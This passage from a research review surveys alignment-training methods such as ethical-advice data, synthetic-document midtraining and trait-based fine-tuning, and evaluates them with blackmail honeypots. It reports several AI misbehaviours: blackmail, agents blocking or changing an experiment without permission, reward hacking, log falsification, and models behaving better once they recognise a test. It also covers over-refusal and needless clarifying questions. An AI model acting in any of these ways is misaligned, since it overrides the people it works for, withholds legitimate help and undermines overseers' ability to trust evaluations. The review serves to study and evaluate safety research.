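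The two kinds of data may still be more similar than they look. According to the appendix, the pipeline first gave a model the failure to fix, which was the AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. The model then listed principles from the constitution that seemed relevant, and the scenarios followed from those principles. The temporary instruction in step 5 quoted the part of the constitution about safety. According to the guidance for improving the prompts, a strength of the existing system prompts was that they gave the model goals that "a poorly aligned model" could misinterpret. The power-grid conversation is about whether an automated system should act without human approval, which is also the central issue in the blackmail test.

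The advice data differ from the test in who faces the dilemma and in having no tools, but the underlying question is often the same. The result is still useful, since a developer who discovers a failure can address it without copying the test. But it doesn't show that general ethical advice would have prevented blackmail. To test that, one would want an advice dataset written by a model that had no information about the failure.

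How different two datasets look to a reader may also be a poor guide to whether training on one affects behaviour on the other. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained open models on one value at a time from Anthropic's constitution and measured how each model's behaviour changed on the other values. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless for predicting these changes, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The similarity between a model's internal activations when it applied the two values was a better predictor, at 0.45. A model's activations might therefore be similar for advice and blackmail even though the texts look nothing alike. Training on the advice may also fail to change behaviour in some situations that seem very similar to it.

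The researchers also used the honeypot results to decide which datasets worked. The model never trained on those tests, but if researchers try enough datasets, one will produce good results partly by luck. The fall from 22% to 1% is too large to be luck, but luck might explain the difference between 3% and 1%.

### Models that recognise the test

The three tests in the average consist of many variations on three stories, and newer models often recognize that the stories are staged, which may make them behave better than they otherwise would.

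The problem is clearest in the models trained on honeypot scenarios. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic examined that model's internal activity and found that representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and became active when the model read the blackmail emails. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned being tested less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested.

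Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from its system card in which Anthropic declines to publish full results for the three scenarios because the model had often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency. The company later claimed that no Claude model has resorted to blackmail in this test since Haiku 4.5, compared with rates of up to 96% for Opus 4. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because it starts with a model that had trained on similar scenarios and could tell it was being tested.

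This objection applies less to the advice experiment. Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published its study of these scenarios, so the study can't have been in its pretraining data. The advice data also contain no staged emails that could teach the model to recognize a honeypot. But the researchers do not report how often the trained models suspected a test, so some of the improvement could still come from suspicion.

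These tests may be harder to interpret with later models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than its predecessors, and that tests can largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internal activity. So far it has found only modest effects on behaviour.

The published scenarios are probably becoming less useful for testing other companies' models too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on models from four developers, and none of them took the harmful action. The paper suggests that developers' training now covers these scenarios because they have been public for so long, and it calls for harder, less public ones.

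Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new failures using Petri, an open-source tool in which one model holds multi-turn conversations with another to bring out misaligned behaviour. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. The Claude models in this test, all from Opus 4.5 onwards, never secretly sabotaged the experiment, but they sometimes blocked or changed it without permission and then told the team. Because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and ran each model only 20 times, their results are weak evidence of how common this behaviour is. The results do show that a model with a perfect score on the blackmail test can still overrule the people it works for.

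### One laboratory, and an unknown cost

All the results for the advice dataset come from Anthropic, which used its own models, tests and constitution. Kutasov and colleagues warn that details they did not document may matter in other settings, and they have no systematic evidence on how the method works at different model sizes. Sonnet 4 was also a fairly easy case, since it scored better than Opus 4 on the alignment tests that Anthropic ran on both. The published figures do not show how 3 million tokens of advice would have affected a model that chose blackmail in 84% of runs.

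The idea that reasons matter more than actions also needs testing outside Anthropic. The nearest comparison so far, Singh's (2026) *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, is only loosely related because it used RL in a simple cooperation game. It found that rewarding a 27B model's moral reasoning worked about as well as rewarding its moral actions, and that both reduced the model's accuracy on an ethical-judgement benchmark by about 11 points.

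Kutasov and colleagues evaluate misbehaviour and knowledge of the constitution. They report no measure of capability loss in the main text or the appendix, such as a comparison between the advice-trained model and the original Sonnet 4 on mathematics, coding or tool use. The loss may well be small, since the dataset is small and the model wrote it itself. But SecAlign left an agent unable to do most of its tasks, even though it also used little data and changed the standard scores only slightly.

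The most likely drawback is excessive caution. Refusing to name a limit for the power grid is defensible, because the model knew little about the network. But training on a few thousand answers like that could teach a model to decline decisions that users reasonably want help with. Testing this would require asking the trained model for ordinary recommendations and counting how often it declines to give one.

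## Training on documents about how an AI behaves

A base model learns from its training text how doctors and detectives behave, and it learns what to expect of AIs the same way. Much of the writing about AIs, from science fiction to research on AI risk, describes machines that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may continue the text as one of those machines would. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and Kutasov and colleagues suspected that something like it caused the blackmail in Anthropic's tests.

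Document training is meant to change the model's expectation of how an AI behaves. The developer trains the model on synthetic articles, stories and reports in which AIs behave well, usually before teaching it to chat. Training uses the ordinary pretraining loss, so the model learns to predict the whole text of a document, not just an assistant's answers. Developers hope the model will form a general picture of how an AI acts and apply it in situations that no document describes. The datasets below range from 14 million to 5.5 billion tokens, which is small next to a pretraining corpus but much larger than the ethical-advice dataset's 3 million.

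### Why use documents instead of chat

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the technique to plant false beliefs. They tested 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The trained models applied the claims in tasks that did not mention them, such as writing software for a smart oven, and usually stood by them when another model argued against them. The training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity.

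When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of documents from fewer distinct prompts, the model still answered direct questions as intended, but it applied the claim less often in other contexts.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether documents are the best way to teach a model claims about an AI's character. They had Claude turn each document from several sets about Claude into a chat, in which a user asks a suitable question and the assistant answers with a lightly rephrased version of the document. Models trained on the documents recalled Anthropic's constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. On open-ended questions about values, which test behaviour more than knowledge, the models trained on documents did only slightly better.

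Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets the model used to learning facts from documents, whereas chat data mostly teach it how to use facts it has already learned. If the assistant in a training chat asserts something unfamiliar, the model may learn that the assistant makes things up instead of learning the fact.

SFT normally computes the loss only on the assistant's response. In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues report that chats used this way planted beliefs less well than documents did, but worked as well as documents when the model was also trained on the user's messages. The format may therefore matter less than how much of the text the model learns to predict. This probably doesn't fully explain Anthropic's result, because the assistant's answer there contained nearly everything in the document, so excluding the user's question from the loss would have left out very little.

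### Adding well-behaved AIs to pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested self-fulfilling misalignment by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a situation with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

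For 2,671 of the questions, language models then wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, in forms such as research papers, news articles and film plots. In one set, the AI chooses the aligned option, and the document explains why it rejected the misaligned one. In the other set, the AI chooses the misaligned option. The remaining 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, had no documents.

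Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text. One model used this text unchanged, and another used a version with most discussion of AI removed. Two more models also trained on one set of synthetic documents, 5.5 billion tokens in all, about 1% of the total. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

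| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The unchanged model's 45% is close to the 50% that random choice would produce, so it is only weak evidence that web text makes a model prefer misbehaviour. But the filtered model chose the aligned options clearly more often, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI did some harm.

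The textbook questions are a partial out-of-distribution test. No documents covered them, but they dealt with risks similar to those in the questions that documents did cover, and the same model wrote both sets in the same two-option format. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that such questions measure what a model is inclined to choose, and that their models were too weak for realistic tests with tools.

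They then gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations for SFT and about 270,000 preference pairs for DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unchanged model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model trained on aligned documents chose it 9% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary post-training, since its safety examples mostly covered misuse by users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI. Oddly, the model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the unchanged one.

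Developers would not have to start pretraining again to use this method. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only during the last billion tokens before post-training, using 500 million tokens of them, the final model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time. The rate was 13.2% when they used about ten times as many documents throughout pretraining.

Aligned documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49% to 45% when used throughout pretraining, and to 47% when used only late. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal. Some individual scores fell more. With documents throughout pretraining, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. With late documents, the MMLU score fell from 53% to 47%. Instruction following hardly changed in any version. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the researchers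 could not repeat the runs to measure how much of this was noise.

### Anthropic's constitution and stories

Kutasov and colleagues first used a base model to generate 14 million tokens of fiction. They prompted it with Anthropic's constitution, followed by a note saying that Claude had written stories about superintelligent AI in which the AI embodies the document, and the model continued with a story. They then trained another base model on these stories, followed by a small set of general chats. It misbehaved significantly less on the honeypot tests than a copy trained only on the chats, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail or situations like those in the tests.

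They then built a much larger collection of documents about the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document and split them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It wrote several documents for each subtype, and a new instance of Claude reviewed and rewrote each one. The instructions called for a range of opinions, including criticism of the constitution, but any quotes from Claude had to fit the constitution completely. Documents that imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way worked better than those that simply asserted that Claude or other AIs follow it.

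Training on a collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 new stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents. A story can narrate a character's thoughts, so it can explain an action as well as show it. These stories showed an AI with good "mental health", meaning that it set boundaries, kept its self-criticism in proportion and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Many were just about hard conversations with users. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

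Training on a large set of documents, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is still too high for a safe release, but the model had received only general chat training afterwards. Training on the ethical-advice dataset reached about 1% with far less text. However, that figure is an average of three tests, and the training started from the finished Claude Sonnet 4, so these numbers can't show which method is better.

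A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Among Anthropic's experimental models, though, those that recalled it better also gave better answers about values and blackmailed less often. The models with better recall had often trained on more documents, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution caused the better behaviour. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can learn a good deal about a character without fully identifying with it.

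To test whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model. They trained three on the constitution documents and then on different chat data for each, and trained the fourth only on general chat and agent data. They then trained all four with RL on tasks designed to make the model harmless. They report in their shorter account that the versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in behaving admirably.

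This was a fairly easy test, because the RL rewarded the same kind of conduct the documents describe. But much of the RL companies now use rewards success at coding and other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encourage cheating.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with RL of that other kind. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the aligned documents published by Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on 230,000 misaligned documents and a third on neither set. The model was about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. All three copies then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no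 safety training, so that any difference in alignment would come from the documents.

As expected, the model trained on aligned documents scored best on the two-option questions from Tice and colleagues, and the model trained on misaligned documents scored worst. All three models scored much higher than those in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

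OpenAI also ran seven chat tests, including tests of compliance with its own rules for models, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT, and a version of the blackmail scenario. Aligned and misaligned documents led to similar results on five of them. The misaligned documents led to better results on a benchmark about concern for human well-being, and the aligned documents led to better results on the blackmail test. Both kinds of documents led to results at least as good as training without them on all seven tests.

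The agentic tests measured whether models secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks they cannot complete honestly. On average across these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained on aligned documents was the best at avoiding colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but the worst on a test about checking a long document.

The documents had no clear effect on general ability, which OpenAI measured with one benchmark of hard science questions and one of competitive programming problems. This looks better than the loss that Tice and colleagues found, but OpenAI's two benchmarks cover much less than the seven in the earlier study, and neither includes the common-sense questions on which the earlier models lost most.

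OpenAI suggests that misaligned documents could help because both kinds of document draw the model's attention to the ways an AI can go wrong. The model might then learn good behaviour faster during RL. This would also explain why misaligned documents helped Tice and colleagues' model after post-training. If OpenAI is right, a document's topic matters more than its moral, at least for these documents. But OpenAI also warns that the documents may have made the models better at noticing when they are being tested, and it did not check for this.

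### What could explain the disagreement

The studies used different documents, later training and tests:

| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fictional AIs in risky situations | Discussions of Claude's constitution, and stories | The same as Tice and colleagues |
| Tokens | 500 million to 5.5 billion | 14 to 350 million | 340 million |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | General chat; in one experiment, RL for harmlessness | SFT and RL for reasoning, without safety data |
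| Main tests | Two-option questions | Honeypot tests and questions about the constitution | Two-option questions, chat tests and agentic tests |
| Result | Large gain | Large gain | Small gain near the training data, none on average in agentic tests |

The amount of text can't explain much of the difference in results, since OpenAI used about as much as Anthropic. Much of the apparent conflict with Tice and colleagues comes from differences in the tests. OpenAI found an effect in the same direction on Tice and colleagues' questions, and Tice and colleagues had run no agentic tests that could have shown a failure. The conflict with Anthropic is also smaller than it first appears. Anthropic's clearest result was on blackmail, the only chat test where OpenAI got better results from training on aligned documents than on misaligned ones.

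The content of the documents is a more likely cause. Anthropic's documents describe one named character and the principles behind its conduct, and later chat training teaches the model to act as that character. The documents OpenAI used are about many invented AIs, and nothing in particular connects the model to any of them. However, Anthropic did not report a comparison with misaligned documents, so we can't tell how much of its gain came from the constitution and how much from training on text about AI ethics in general. Google DeepMind also had difficulties when it tried to teach a written description of conduct through documents, so content alone does not guarantee success.

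Later training probably matters as well. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined it in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some documents described AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and others described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one kind or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had determined what it learned from the ambiguous examples.

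This influence was easy to remove. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who relied on asking the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

Baines and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the ambiguous cases, using a different model. Charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 points after RL without a thinking step. With a thinking step, the documents gave the model a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during RL. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew. The RL never penalised following the charter, so even neutral RL can weaken what a model has learned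 from documents. This fits OpenAI's result, although most of these experiments were run only once and the setting is very artificial.

In another experiment, the documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples, which all followed the charter, left out two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents showing AIs applying the two clauses with general descriptions of AIs that follow them. This is a serious limitation, because document training is supposed to cover situations a developer can't demonstrate.

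Documents may also work better for adding an idea than for replacing one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws in their tests. They then used RL on coding problems with faulty tests, so that the model learned to cheat. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave in other ways, but the researchers hoped that a model that saw cheating as harmless would not.

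Training on the documents made the model speak well of reward hacking, even under pressure, and approve of its own cheating. Yet after RL it misbehaved more than a model that had never trained on them, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A short instruction during RL that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented the wider misbehaviour in a model without the documents. When Jose and Stastny instead used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, which the model did not already connect with it, RL brought out those views as intended. They conclude that the existing link between cheating and bad character was too strong to override.

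If that is right, Anthropic had the easier task. An early Claude model's pretraining data contained many depictions of bad AIs but little about Claude's constitution, so the documents mostly added new information.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success by deliberately inventing a new idea. Their team included Tice and the first author of OpenAI's study. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained it on 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs as misbehaving only in a "quarantine" mode marked by that token. Then they fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompt but not trained on the documents. The documents also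 reduced other kinds of misbehaviour from 41% to 17%.

This shows that documents can shape what a large model learns from later training. But the results did not replicate reliably in versions with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. During fine-tuning, an ordinary system prompt telling the model to give harmful advice worked at least as well without any documents.

### Starting at the beginning of pretraining

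Training on documents in midtraining still leaves the model with the picture of AIs it formed over hundreds of billions of earlier tokens. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to instill the desired character from the start. Rather than write separate documents, they had a language model insert short first-person comments into existing ones, judging the preceding text against a written constitution. A special token before each comment marked the change of speaker, and the finished assistant later responded after the same token. The model thus learned the assistant's views from the comments while still learning about the world from the original text.

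The researchers annotated every document that a classifier rated as harmful, together with an equal amount of harmless text. This came to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. The comments average 53 tokens, so they add only 2.7 billion tokens to the corpus's 500 billion.

One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage. After identical SFT, Minder and colleagues tested both on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The early model chose the risky option, such as hiding the fraud, 19 percentage points less often than the late model, which did no better than a model trained without any comments. Early training also led the model to rank truthfulness and justice as its highest values, while the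 other models favored learning and creativity.

The advantage was only about 4 points in a smaller experiment, which trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues infer that the benefit of starting early grows with scale. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, particularly with a single pretraining run for each version, but the result is a reason not to dismiss the method based on small experiments.

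Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The late model resisted them at least as well as the early one, and both resisted them better than models without comments. A developer who mainly wants reliable refusals could therefore add the comments at the end.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who found that documents used late in training worked nearly as well as those used early. The difference may come from the tests. Most of Tice and colleagues' questions closely matched the situations in their documents, and recent exposure to similar text should help with those. The dilemmas in the other study required the model to extend its values to unfamiliar cases. The two studies also used different kinds of text, so this explanation is a guess.

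Early training helped on the dilemmas mainly when the later chat data matched the character in the comments. Minder and colleagues therefore rewrote the answers in their 300,000 SFT conversations so that the assistant expressed the same values in the same reflective style. With the original answers, most of the advantage disappeared. They call this connection between the character and the assistant persona binding. The loss without it resembles the gap that Anthropic found between its model's answers about Claude and its answers about itself.

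When the connection held, some of what the model had learned in pretraining carried over. The researchers removed every SFT example that cited particular articles of the constitution, and the early model still cited those articles 21% as often as it had with the full data. A model trained without the comments never cited them.

Further training weakened the effect. After training on 60,000 chemistry education examples, all the models made worse choices in the dilemmas, although the early ones still did better than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of the lost performance on both the dilemmas and the jailbreaks.

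The models kept their general ability, apart from a small drop in the larger models that saw the comments in the final stage. The main drawback is the computation needed to produce the data, because another model has to read part of each annotated document before commenting on it, and so processes far more text than it writes. At the same rate of commenting, a corpus as large as the one for Olmo 3's main pretraining stage would need about 32 billion tokens of comments. The true figure would be lower, because only the web text needs comments, not the mathematics or code.

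Starting early also makes mistakes harder to fix. A developer who wants to change the constitution can rewrite documents used late in training and train for another few hundred million tokens, but changing comments spread throughout pretraining requires pretraining the model again. Minder and colleagues have not yet tested whether the values persist through RL, the stage at which OpenAI's gains faded.

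## Turning a written description of conduct into training data

Companies that publish rules for their models also revise them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec, the company's main statement of such rules, as an evolving mixture of background values and explicit rules. Values built into pretraining are hard to update, so a developer that keeps changing its rules has good reason to teach them in post-training. But SFT and DPO need specific prompts and responses, and a written set of rules contains few of them.

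Two projects from 2026 automated the conversion. Google DeepMind had a model write example responses that displayed good traits from a list, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on those responses. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs from rules in the Model Spec and trained three open models on the pairs.

### A list of traits for Gemini

According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together rather than from later stages such as RL. This gave the company's interpretability team a reason to work on SFT data.

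The team began with a traits document, a short bulleted list of good qualities such as "appropriate agency", which includes asking for clarification when a request is too vague. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, then wrote the training data using a pipeline much like Anthropic's for ethical advice. For each trait, it invented scenarios, answered them with the trait in its system prompt, and rewrote the answers. The team told it not to exaggerate the trait or mention the document. A scoring model then discarded unrealistic or poor responses, and a final step removed overly similar prompts.

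To check each prompt before settling on it, the team had a model answer it without any guidance and passed that answer to the reviewing model. Suppose the prompt asks how to support a grieving friend, and the unguided answer offers only platitudes. The reviewer can add details to the prompt that make the platitudes unhelpful, so that a good answer has to engage with the situation.

Google DeepMind recommends that developers with little money use their best model only for critique and rewriting. It found that a model could produce a better answer by rewriting even a bad draft than by answering in one attempt. This agrees with Anthropic's experiment, where the final rewrite accounted for nearly all the benefit.

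### Four tests unlike the training data

The synthetic chats were all single-turn requests for difficult advice. The team chose four safety tests that differed from them in at least one important way.

| Test | What the model faces | Main difference from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | As a therapist, it talks to a model playing a client with escalating delusions | Sustained pressure over many turns |
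| ODCV | It has strong performance incentives to break a constraint | Tool use |
| Agentic misalignment | Its goals or autonomy are under threat, and it could, for example, leak information | Tool use over many turns |
| Audit agents | Another model spends five turns trying to make it violate one of the traits | An opponent that changes its strategy |

Training on the chats improved results on all four tests, some slightly and others significantly. Training on the documents improved most of them, and the gains often added to those from the chats. General ability, measured by side-by-side comparisons of chat answers and by coding tasks, was mostly unchanged.

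These results are good evidence that example responses can change behaviour in unfamiliar situations, although the four tests aren't equally independent. The audit looked for violations of the same traits the data taught, and the team used it to improve its method. The team thought overfitting was less likely with the audit than with a fixed test, because the auditor adapts its attack, but the other three results are still better evidence of transfer.

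The two tests with tools have a different problem, because a model that is bad at using tools may invent an excuse for not acting, which can look like a principled refusal. The synthetic chats contained no tool calls, and some early versions of the model did get worse at using tools. Coding results stayed about the same, which makes this a less likely explanation for the final models' gains.

### Were preference pairs worth the trouble?

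The team also tried preference pairs. For each prompt, it generated a second response without the trait in the system prompt, checked that this response did not fit the trait closely, and used it as the rejected response. Ordinary DPO made the rejected responses extremely unlikely instead of making the preferred ones more likely.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the DPO loss, in which $s(y_l)$, the change in the rejected response's log-probability, can fall without limit. Cutting a rejected response's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers $s(y_l)$ by 4.6 and reduces the loss as much as making the preferred response 100 times more likely.

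Their alternative, bounded DPO, replaces $s(y_l)$ with

$$\tilde s(y_l) = \log\big(\lambda\, e^{s(y_l)} + 1 - \lambda\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This quantity can't fall below $\log(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the limit is −0.69, and the same cut from 1% to 0.01% already brings it to −0.68. Any further progress has to come almost entirely from the preferred response. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the preferred response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, provided every training step lowers the loss.

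Google DeepMind found that bounded DPO only sometimes gave slightly better results than SFT, and that its settings were harder to tune. The team concluded that it was not worth using instead of SFT.

### Sensible examples that teach a bad habit

To teach appropriate agency, the team generated examples of the model asking for clarification when a user's request was underspecified. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

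Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 1,000 vague requests, all answered with a clarifying question. A model can fit these data perfectly by asking a question every time, without learning to distinguish vague requests from clear ones. If the dataset also includes 9,000 clear requests with direct answers, a model that ignores the request does best by asking 10% of the time, which gives an average loss of about 0.33 on the choice between asking and answering. A model that can tell the requests apart can bring that loss close to zero.

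Reading examples one at a time won't reveal a fault like this, so the team built a procedure that examines the dataset as a whole:

1. Scan: a language model reads batches of transcripts and lists the recurring patterns in each batch, whether in structure, rhetoric or behaviour.
2. Cluster: the pipeline merges similar patterns and keeps only those that appeared in more than one scan.
3. Count: a scoring model checks a larger sample for each remaining pattern, using both a loose and a strict definition.

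When one version of the model did worse on the delusion test, the team used this procedure to find that too many training answers opened by validating the user's feelings. They suspected that this habit led the model to accept the user's delusions too. To test this, they removed those examples and retrained the model. In a separate run, they removed answers whose first sentence directly agreed or disagreed with the user's premise. Each pattern had appeared in more than 20% of the data.

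Both filtered models scored about as well on delusions as the one trained on all the synthetic data, and much better than a model trained on none of it. This is evidence against the team's first diagnosis. But the filtering changed the model's style. Emotionally validating openings fell from 26% to 20% of responses, and direct verdicts on the premise fell from 52% to 41%. A model can therefore pick up habits that a safety score doesn't measure, so it is worth examining the data directly.

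The reductions are small, given that the filters targeted these exact patterns. Some of the remaining cases may come from the ordinary SFT data or from examples the filter missed. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggests another explanation. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. The trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but did so much less often when the answers came from Olmo's own dataset.

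For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Deleting these examples had almost no effect on the doubts about the year. Keeping the prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's removed the doubts. The team found the same contrast for blackmail, using 540 prompts that led to role-play. Apparently, when the clearest examples of a behaviour are missing, the model learns it from milder or related ones. If openings work the same way, rewriting the answers with unwanted openings would probably work better than deleting them.

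### Mixing in ordinary data

Google DeepMind's main remedy for side effects was to train on the synthetic chats and Gemini's ordinary SFT data together. When it trained on the synthetic chats alone, after the ordinary training, the model was much more likely to behave strangely. Every synthetic prompt gave the model an opportunity to show a trait, so the dataset left out many kinds of request. The ordinary data filled these gaps and also preserved the model's ability to use tools.

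This doesn't always work. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced a similar fault in Tülu 3 to about 250 of its nearly one million SFT examples. In these examples, the response corrects a false premise in the question, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned from them to deny true premises too, and told users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. The rest of the data did not prevent this. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a related fault. When Murray and colleagues asked it whether 5+8=13, it said this was incorrect and gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer.

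They then retrained models with different amounts of data about inventions. Removing the false-premise questions reduced the wrong denials, as did adding similar questions with true premises and ordinary answers. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. The added questions helped because they resembled the false-premise ones but called for a different response. For a model that asks too many clarifying questions, the equivalent would be clear requests that look a little like vague ones.

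### Weeks lost to document training

Google DeepMind also trained Gemini on synthetic blog posts, emails, Reddit threads and research papers about a Gemini with the desired traits. It followed the method of *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026), which used such documents to influence what a model learns from later chat examples. Google DeepMind spent many weeks of staff time on this without positive results, and often saw severe capability loss.

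The team thinks starting from a pretrained model helped. Document training can damage chat skills that a model has already learned in SFT, whereas a pretrained model learns them after document training. Starting from a finished chat model also made the tests harder to interpret, because the team had to work out whether the model had refused to use a tool or had forgotten how.

Documents taught the model to name the traits much more effectively than chats alone did. When the team asked for "three important values", its early document-trained models were more likely to give values from the traits document. But these models did not reliably act on those values in conversation.

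Many of the documents used a clichéd plot in which a character criticised something Gemini had done and then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. The team suspects that this sent a confusing signal, because much of the text was criticism of the behaviour it was meant to teach. It banned such plots, along with text that read like corporate propaganda. It also planned each document by deciding which trait to show, what Gemini would do, and how the reader would learn why.

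The traits document may have mattered too. A short list led the generating model to force traits into situations where they did not belong. The version that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. All of this advice comes from comparing datasets that worked with datasets that failed. The team calls its post an informal update and did not systematically test these features one at a time.

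### How SpecAlign turns rules into pairs

Google DeepMind's pipeline asks for good behaviour and then improves it. SpecAlign searches for bad behaviour and builds a pair around it.

Wang and colleagues first split their source into individual rules and labelled each one by topic, by whether it required or forbade something, and by the stage of answering to which it applied. They then sampled ten small specifications of 8 to 13 rules, each covering all the stages and a range of topics. The paper includes one complete case, whose specification has eight rules. They tell the model to be warm, to keep refusals short and to show big-picture thinking about the user's long-term goals, among other things. The case proceeds as follows:

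1. The search starts from a seed prompt, in which a healthcare AI must choose between a high-paying private client and a community clinic.
2. A planner model suggests an attack based on role-play and urgency. It can draw on earlier attacks that worked.
3. An attacker model writes the prompt. The user casts the model as the director of a clinic close to collapse. A wealthy donor will help only if a private client gets priority, and the user asks how to secure the money.
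4. A defender model answers. It recommends following medical need, being open about the decision, and negotiating with the donor or finding other funds.
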